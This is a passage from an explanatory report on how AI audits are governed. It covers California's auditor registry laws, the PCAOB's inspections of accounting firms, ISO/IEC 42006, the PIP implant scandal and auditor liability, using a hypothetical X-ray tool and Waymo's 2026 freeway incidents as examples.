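The maker of the hypothetical X-ray tool could plan to retrain the model on images from new bedside scanners. The protocol would require testing on at least 200 collapsed lungs imaged with each new make of scanner, with at least 189 detected, and no loss of accuracy on the older scanners. Extending the tool to children would fall outside the plan because it would change the intended use. Similarly, the EU's AI Act does not require a new assessment for a change that the provider planned and documented at the first one.

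An auditing committee could use such a plan to decide which updates leave its opinion in force. However, the maker runs the tests itself, so it might try ten versions on the same 200 images and release the one that passed, perhaps by luck. The auditors should therefore hold the test images, limit how often the maker may use them, and compare the list of releases with the plan. They also need to see the failed attempts, since a version that passed on the tenth try deserves less confidence than one that passed on the first.

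### Which of Waymo's troubles would reopen an audit?

In November 2026, several driverless taxis from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, entered a construction closure on a freeway, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo, which says there were no injuries or collisions, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). By the end of the month, it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

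Waymo has commissioned outside audits of parts of its operation. In 2025 it announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, had audited two of its programmes. One concerns the remote staff who advise a car that is unsure what to do, and the other how the company works with police and firefighters. Neither amounts to an opinion on how safely the cars drive. If an auditor had given such an opinion on freeway and city driving, the events of November would have affected it in different ways:

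| Event | Should it reopen the audit? |
|---|---|
| Cars enter a construction closure | Yes. Closures are an ordinary part of driving, and several cars made the same mistake. |
| A car tries to pass patrol cars | Yes, including the audit of work with police. |
| California's freeway bar | Not by itself. It adds no evidence about the cars, but the opinion should no longer cover freeways there. |
| Waymo's pause | No, because it lowers the risk. Restarting should require a review, which should ask why the first pause did not prevent a second. |
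| A recall with a fix | Yes, for the new software. The auditors should test the repair and check that it has not caused other faults. |
| A recall without a fix | Yes. The opinion should exclude the affected situations until a repair exists. |

The auditors should also look more closely at city driving, where Waymo was still giving more than half a million rides a week in mid-November. If the same software recognises closures there, the fault may not be confined to freeways.

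Waymo could point to its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Even if the comparison somewhat favors Waymo, the difference is large and is a good reason not to withdraw the whole opinion over one incident. But an average over all roads can hide a fault in a rare situation, as the X-ray tool's 93% did, and the data end before the November events. The distance is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their calculation does not apply directly because Waymo updated its software during that period.

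## Who oversees the auditors

A hospital can rarely tell good audit work from bad. Suppose the auditors of the hypothetical X-ray tool had left out the 20 images it could not process, raising its measured detection rate above the required 90%. They could have signed a clean opinion, and the hospital could not have learned from the published report that the tool failed its requirement.

### Five ways to check an auditor

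Governments and professions have five main tools for holding auditors to account. They would deal with the omitted images in different ways:

| Tool | How it works | Would it reveal the omission? |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The auditor gives a public agency its name, qualifications and methods, and the agency can strike it off | Only if someone complains, because the agency does not examine the audit |
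| Accreditation | A higher body examines the firm's procedures and staff, and usually watches them at work | Perhaps. Assessors might notice that the firm has no rule for images the tool cannot process |
| Inspection of past audits | Outside inspectors choose finished audits and go through the working papers | Yes, if they choose this audit and the firm kept the full list of images |
| Professional discipline | A tribunal hears a complaint against the person who signed | Only after someone else has found the error, but it can then stop that person from signing again |
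| Civil liability | People who suffered a loss sue the auditor | Possibly, once patients have died and their lawyers have obtained the papers |

Registration, discipline and lawsuits all depend on an outsider noticing a problem. This is a serious weakness in AI auditing because much of the evidence is confidential. The hospital never sees the list of test images, and researchers cannot repeat a test on a frontier model that its developer has not released.

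Inspectors who review an auditor's working papers can still miss invented data, because the papers will match the report. To catch it, someone independent has to re-check the measurements, as in Gujarat.

### California's auditor registry

On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, AB 1405 and SB 813. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, California is the first US state to regulate who may conduct AI audits.

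AB 1405 creates a public registry. It applies to a "covered AI audit", meaning an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct one without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered auditor must:

- give the agency its certifications, the California laws it audits against, and its operating procedure, including the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate;
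- turn down an audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence (a reasonable audit fee does not count);
- never evaluate its own work, such as a control it designed for the auditee;
- keep off the team anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the auditee in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit;
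- state in the report what it did not assess, and any material gaps in its evidence or access;
- keep the report and the documents that support it for at least ten years.

The ban on self-review would exclude the firm that had advised the maker of the hypothetical X-ray tool on its test method. But the law may not apply to an audit of that tool, because a hospital that wants to know how many collapsed lungs the tool misses is not necessarily checking compliance with a California statute.

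The 12-month bar covers only the period before the audit. An individual auditor may not seek or negotiate a job with the auditee while taking part in the audit, but may accept one the day after it ends. An earlier version of the bill would have made auditors wait 12 months, but legislators removed that rule. An auditor who hopes to apply for a job after the audit has much the same reason to be lenient as one who is already negotiating.

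Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and the law bars audit firms from punishing employees who do so. The agency can investigate a report, remove the auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to correct or contest the problem, and refer the case to the attorney general. The law does not require the agency to inspect audits routinely. New York City also relied on complaints to enforce its hiring-audit law, and missed most of the problems that state reviewers later found. California's protection for employees may therefore be the most valuable part of its law, because an audit firm's own staff are most likely to know about a bad audit.

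Licensed accountants can meet the independence and reporting rules by following their own profession's standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about them. This avoids regulating them twice, although the board presumably has little experience judging whether someone tested a model properly.

### A voluntary tier, and its effect on lawsuits

SB 813 adds a higher, voluntary tier. The agency will designate some auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs) if they have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency will consider whether they have enough technical experts, manage conflicts of interest and are free from the assessed company's control. An IVO may charge market rates, but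 its fee may not depend on the result.

Each IVO must report every year on its methods and any relevant changes to its funding or governance. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and these must take into account false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity matters because an IVO may hold information about unreleased models that is worth stealing.

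Neither law requires a company to commission an audit, but SB 813 may give it a reason to. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard the law identifies is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to the summary on Mondaq, the phrase is unclear but may mean that courts can treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

An audit could also hurt the company that paid for it. If the X-ray tool's maker ignored the auditors' warning about bedside images, a dead patient's family might use the report to show that the maker knew of the danger. The clause does not address the auditor's own liability.

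Earlier versions of SB 813 gave developers far more protection. The March 2025 version gave them civil immunity for harm from an AI model that a designated private body had certified (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). By May, legislators had weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). The final wording seems better, because immunity would have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier and left a patient with no claim against the developer even if the certifier had made a mistake.

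On September 18, after a series of incidents in which AI agents hacked other companies, Newsom moved some of the deadlines forward in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026):

| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline after the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish criteria and procedures for IVOs | January 1, 2028 | May 1, 2027 |
| Open the registry and the channel for reporting misconduct | January 1, 2029 | December 1, 2027 |
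| Ban unregistered auditors from covered audits | January 1, 2029 | Unchanged |

For 13 months, then, auditors will be able to register but will not have to.

### Arguments over the California laws

CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, as saying that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework". She was also worried about the auditors, and says in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that evaluators have told her they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic investor, supported the two bills as complementary measures.

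The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group for software companies, opposed both. It argued that California was creating an auditing regime before the infrastructure for it existed, and that separate state rules would add to fragmentation while national and international standards were still developing. In a submission on an earlier version of AB 1405, BSA (2025) also called AI auditing immature and said impact assessments were a better tool.

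The objection about standards has some force. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow recognised industry standards only where suitable ones exist, so in many areas a registered auditor can still choose its own. But this is a weak reason to leave the trade unregulated, since incompetent auditors can already sell opinions, as New York's experience with hiring software showed. SB 813 also requires the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable, and to accept audits that a company has already undergone for similar purposes. Impact assessments would not answer Bauer-Kahan's point, because companies usually write their own. The Alliance's members include companies that these auditors might examine.

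California may soon go further. Recommendations that Newsom released on November 18 would have the state license auditors and revoke the licences of those who lack independence or expertise, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The state would also consider assigning auditors to companies itself. In October, METR's Rif Saurous had told state senators that auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. Licensed organisations would also give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*; Illinois does not require this.

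One recommendation would fund a public computing service through a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay to auditors. This could work against the other recommendations because, as long as audits remain voluntary, higher prices may lead companies to buy fewer or smaller ones. All of the recommendations need legislation, which can be introduced from December 7.

Virginia is at an earlier stage. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the state's HB 797 directs a commission on technology and science to recommend legislation on licensing IVOs, and a bill could follow in early 2027. The coalition campaigns for such laws.

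### How the United States inspects audit firms

California's registry lacks regular inspections of auditors, the tool that American regulators rely on most heavily in company finance. Until 2002, American audit firms largely reviewed one another's work. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and funded by fees from listed companies and securities brokers. The board registers audit firms, sets auditing standards, inspects past audits and punishes violations. It conducts annual inspections of firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and inspects firms that audit 100 or fewer at least once every three years.

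Inspectors review some of a firm's audits, mostly ones with a higher risk of error and a few chosen at random. They don't repeat the audit, but read the working papers and question the team, concentrating on the difficult parts, such as how the auditors checked the value of a bank's loans. The most serious deficiency is signing an opinion without enough evidence, even if the accounts turn out to be correct. By the same rule, an auditor who signed a clean opinion on the X-ray tool without testing any bedside images would have done a deficient audit, even if the tool worked perfectly on those images.

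The PCAOB found deficiencies of this kind in 34% of the audits it inspected in 2021, 40% in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. At the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024. These figures overstate the rate for all audits because inspectors look for risky ones, but they are still high for a licensed profession with detailed standards and two decades of inspections. AI auditors have no comparable standards or history of inspections and are unlikely to do better.

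Inspections seem to improve audits. Some countries have refused to let the PCAOB inspect local firms that audit US-listed companies. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Phillip Lamoreaux, 2016) compares firms in those countries with firms that the board could inspect. The firms open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' internal controls. Countries that refuse inspections may differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

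The system also has weaknesses. Published inspection reports do not name the companies whose audits were deficient, and criticism of a firm's quality controls stays confidential if the firm deals with it within 12 months. Firms can also prepare if they learn which audits inspectors will review. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty after former senior staff obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect and reviewed the working papers before the inspectors arrived. An inspector of AI audits would have to keep secret which audits it plans to inspect and require auditors to lock their files soon after signing their reports.

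### Would a similar board work for AI?

An AI audit oversight board could read evidence that the public cannot, such as the material Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment of its research speed. There are also few frontier developers, so if each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord had one audit a year, the board could inspect every audit instead of a sample.

A small market also has disadvantages. The board would have to recruit from the same few experts as the auditors and developers, and its inspectors might hope to work for those organizations later. A deficiency rate would mean little, since one bad audit out of six is 17%. The larger difficulty is that inspectors need a standard to judge audits against. The accounting board began by adopting the profession's existing auditing standards, but AI auditing has nothing as complete.

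In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), David Manheim and colleagues proposed a separate remedy for this, a permanent board that develops audit standards and keeps updating them. They point to the bodies that govern such work in aviation, nuclear power and accounting. They argue that publishing more standards could do harm, because inconsistent ones would multiply and the technology would soon outgrow them.

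California nearly created something similar. The version of SB 813 described in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) would have set up a seven-member commission. Two members would have come from businesses that develop or use AI. The others would have been an academic expert, a representative of civil society, a representative of workers, and the attorney general and the president of the state accountancy board, or people they chose. The commission would have published minimum and more advanced standards and reviewed them at least once a year.

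The law as passed leaves the decisions to the Government Operations Agency, advised by working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the systems best, but they have an interest in standards their employers already meet. Company representatives would have held two of the commission's seven seats, but the law sets no limit on their share of a working group.

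The case for a standards board seems stronger than the case for starting inspections immediately. Without agreed standards, inspectors could only replace the auditor's judgement with their own. They could still begin by checking for basic failures that can be identified without a new standard, such as missing records or a conclusion that the evidence does not support.

Overseeing audits of a narrow product requires fewer new institutions. Anyone inspecting an audit of the X-ray tool would need to understand radiology and medical statistics, so a medical device regulator would probably be better suited to the work than a general AI board.

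### Certifying the certifiers: ISO/IEC 42006

The international standard ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for firms that audit and certify AI management systems. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out the policies, roles and procedures that these systems should contain.

ISO/IEC 42006 builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for firms that certify management systems. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a firm may not offer consultancy on management systems, must visit its clients every year, and must reassess them fully every three years. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements specific to AI, including what auditors must know about the technology and how much time an audit needs. A national accreditation body can use both standards to decide whether a firm is competent and impartial.

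A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 does not show that a product is safe. The maker of the invented X-ray tool might have excellent procedures, and a certifier could confirm that staff had tested the tool on bedside images, recorded the 77.5% detection rate and discussed it at a meeting. But ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum detection rate, so the maker could keep its certificate while selling a tool that fails. For this reason, ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids companies to put the certification mark on a product or its packaging. Firms that certify products follow a different standard, ISO/IEC 17065.

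The certificate is still useful to a hospital, because a maker that does not control changes can easily spoil a good product. But the hospital should also ask for test results.

### The PIP breast implants

A scandal over breast implants showed how much an auditor can miss when it mainly checks a company's procedures and documents. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, was the notified body for Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer that sold silicone implants around the world. It examined PIP's quality management system and the implant's design file, and its approval allowed PIP to put the CE mark on its implants.

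PIP's design file specified medical-grade silicone, but for years the company filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone that nobody had approved for use in the body. TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between November 1998 and March 2008. It announced each visit in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. During that period TÜV Rheinland never examined PIP's business records or ordered tests on an implant.

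The French medicines regulator uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. About 300,000 women had received PIP implants. A French court later sentenced the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

Many of the women sued TÜV Rheinland, because PIP was bankrupt. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, argued that a look at PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that it was not using the approved silicone. TÜV Rheinland replied that PIP had deceived it too, and that it had done what the rules required. The courts disagreed with one another:

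| Year | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Commercial court, Toulon | TÜV Rheinland must pay compensation |
| 2015 | Court of Appeal, Aix-en-Provence | Overturned: it had met its obligations |
| 2017 | Court of Justice of the EU | A notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. It must act if it has evidence that a device may not comply. National law decides whether it owes patients damages |
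| 2017 | Federal Court of Justice, Germany | Rejected Schmitt's claim |
| 2018 | Court of Cassation, France | Set aside the 2015 ruling |
| 2020 | Federal Court of Justice, Germany | A notified body that breaches its duties can be liable to patients; sent a health insurer's claim back to a lower court |
| 2021 | Court of Appeal, Paris | TÜV Rheinland had been negligent |

The 2017 EU ruling showed that the problem lay more in the rules than in the auditor's work. TÜV Rheinland could largely follow the procedure and still certify an implant whose contents it had never tested. Auditors of an AI system would be in the same position if they approved the maker's documents without checking which version hospitals were running.

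### Tighter rules for notified bodies

The European Commission tightened supervision of notified bodies in 2013 and recommended surprise visits. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, made many of the changes binding:

- Notified bodies must visit each manufacturer without warning at least once every five years and test samples of its devices.
- For the highest-risk devices, they must check, where appropriate, that the amount of material a company bought matches the number of devices it made. This might well have exposed PIP.
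- The same lead auditor may not take part in audits of one manufacturer for more than three years in a row.
- Experts from the Commission and other EU states join the national authority in assessing a body before it can be designated.

Stricter supervision reduced the number of auditors, at least at first. Only about 20 notified bodies had qualified under the regulation when it began to apply. In 2023 the EU extended the compliance deadline for many older devices to 2027 or 2028, partly because there were too few notified bodies to assess them in time.

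The AI Act could have the same problem. EU states could designate notified bodies under it from August 2025, but apparently had designated none by the end of that year. The later start dates for high-risk systems give them more time. For the hypothetical X-ray tool, auditors could do the equivalent of checking PIP's invoices by visiting a hospital unannounced and comparing the installed model's digital fingerprint with the approved model's.

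### Audit firms that want rules for auditors

The White House Accord requires an external auditor but sets no qualifications for the job, which some people in the auditing business have complained about. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai, chief executive of the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, points out that two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigour. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties before work begins, published methods, and independent review of assessors' work.

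Patrick Sullivan, vice president of strategy and innovation at the audit firm A-LIGN, made a similar appeal in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026). He also argued that a credible market protects auditors who work properly from being undercut by those who don't.

Both firms stand to profit from such rules, since Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and A-LIGN sells audits under ISO/IEC 42001. If the government required accreditation that established firms already hold, it could exclude newer competitors, including research groups that know more about frontier models. But the argument about undercutting is sound, since an honest firm in Gujarat could hardly have matched the prices of auditors who skipped the measurements.

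Desai concedes that her own profession lacks some of the necessary skills. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence. She writes that neither background is enough for every part of an audit. Rules could therefore require an audit team to demonstrate both sets of skills, whatever kind of firm it works for.

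### Too few qualified auditors

Any of these rules could also worsen a shortage of qualified auditors. According to Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* cites an AI company that made the same point about concentrated talent. Audits also need other kinds of expertise. Jefferson Public Radio describes guidelines by Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology and his colleagues that list privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety.

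California's 12-month bar is fairly narrow. It applies only to people auditing their own former employer, and only if they had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. An engineer who left Anthropic last month could audit OpenAI's safeguards immediately. A ban on anyone who had recently worked for any frontier developer would exclude many more people and probably add little independence.

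Audit quality can improve when some auditors leave the market. In *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (2011), Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that more than 600 small American firms stopped auditing listed companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and that these firms had been doing worse work than those that stayed. Their former clients seem to have received better audits from the firms that replaced them. But those clients had hundreds of other firms to choose from. Only a handful of organisations can audit a frontier developer, and if strict rules drove out one or two of them, companies might have no independent auditor to hire.

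### Would liability improve audits or drive auditors away?

Liability gives an auditor a financial reason to be careful. Suppose the auditors of the invented X-ray tool could test another 160 bedside images for $40,000, which would cut their chance of overlooking a serious fault from 10% to 4%. If an overlooked fault harmed patients to the value of $5 million and the auditors had to pay, the extra test would save them, on average,

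(0.10 − 0.04) × $5,000,000 = $300,000.

They would have good reason to run it. Without liability, they would weigh the $40,000 only against their conscience and reputation.

The remaining 4% risk would still cost auditors $200,000 on average, which they would have to add to their fee or insure against. A small firm that could do neither might stop auditing medical tools. Others might protect themselves by narrowing the audit's scope and filling the report with disclaimers, which would make it less useful to a hospital.

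In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to make accountants liable for ordinary negligence to everyone who might rely on their work. Judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". An auditor of a frontier model could face such liability, since millions of people may use the model.

The threat of a lawsuit is a much weaker incentive for careful auditing when a fault could cause a catastrophe, because an audit firm can lose no more than it owns. Suppose a firm worth $20 million could spend $2 million on an extra test that reduces its chance of missing a fault by six percentage points, and the fault would cause $1 billion of harm. Society would gain $60 million on average from the test. The firm would gain only 0.06 × $20 million, or $1.2 million, so it would have no financial reason to run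 the test.

The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's accounts, as a sign of how much auditors stake on their reputation. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002, and it stopped auditing listed companies. By the time the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, the firm had lost its clients. Its collapse also left the largest companies with four big firms to choose from instead of five, which has given regulators reason to hesitate before imposing a penalty that might destroy another. They would face the same dilemma with the few organisations that can audit frontier models.

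Capping auditors' liability can make it insurable. Germany, for example, caps an auditor's liability for ordinary negligence in the audit of a listed company at €16 million, but sets no cap for gross negligence. A similar rule could suit audits of the X-ray tool, with the cap based on how many patients a typical fault might harm. The auditors would be liable for carelessly dropping the 20 images, but not for a fault that a competent test could have missed.

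Auditors also need protection from companies that sue over an unfavourable opinion. If an auditor can be sued for a harsh report but not for a lenient one, liability makes audits worse. Legislators could protect findings that auditors reached honestly and supported with evidence. For frontier models, where no audit firm could pay for the worst outcome, legislators would have to rely more on inspecting audits before anything goes wrong.
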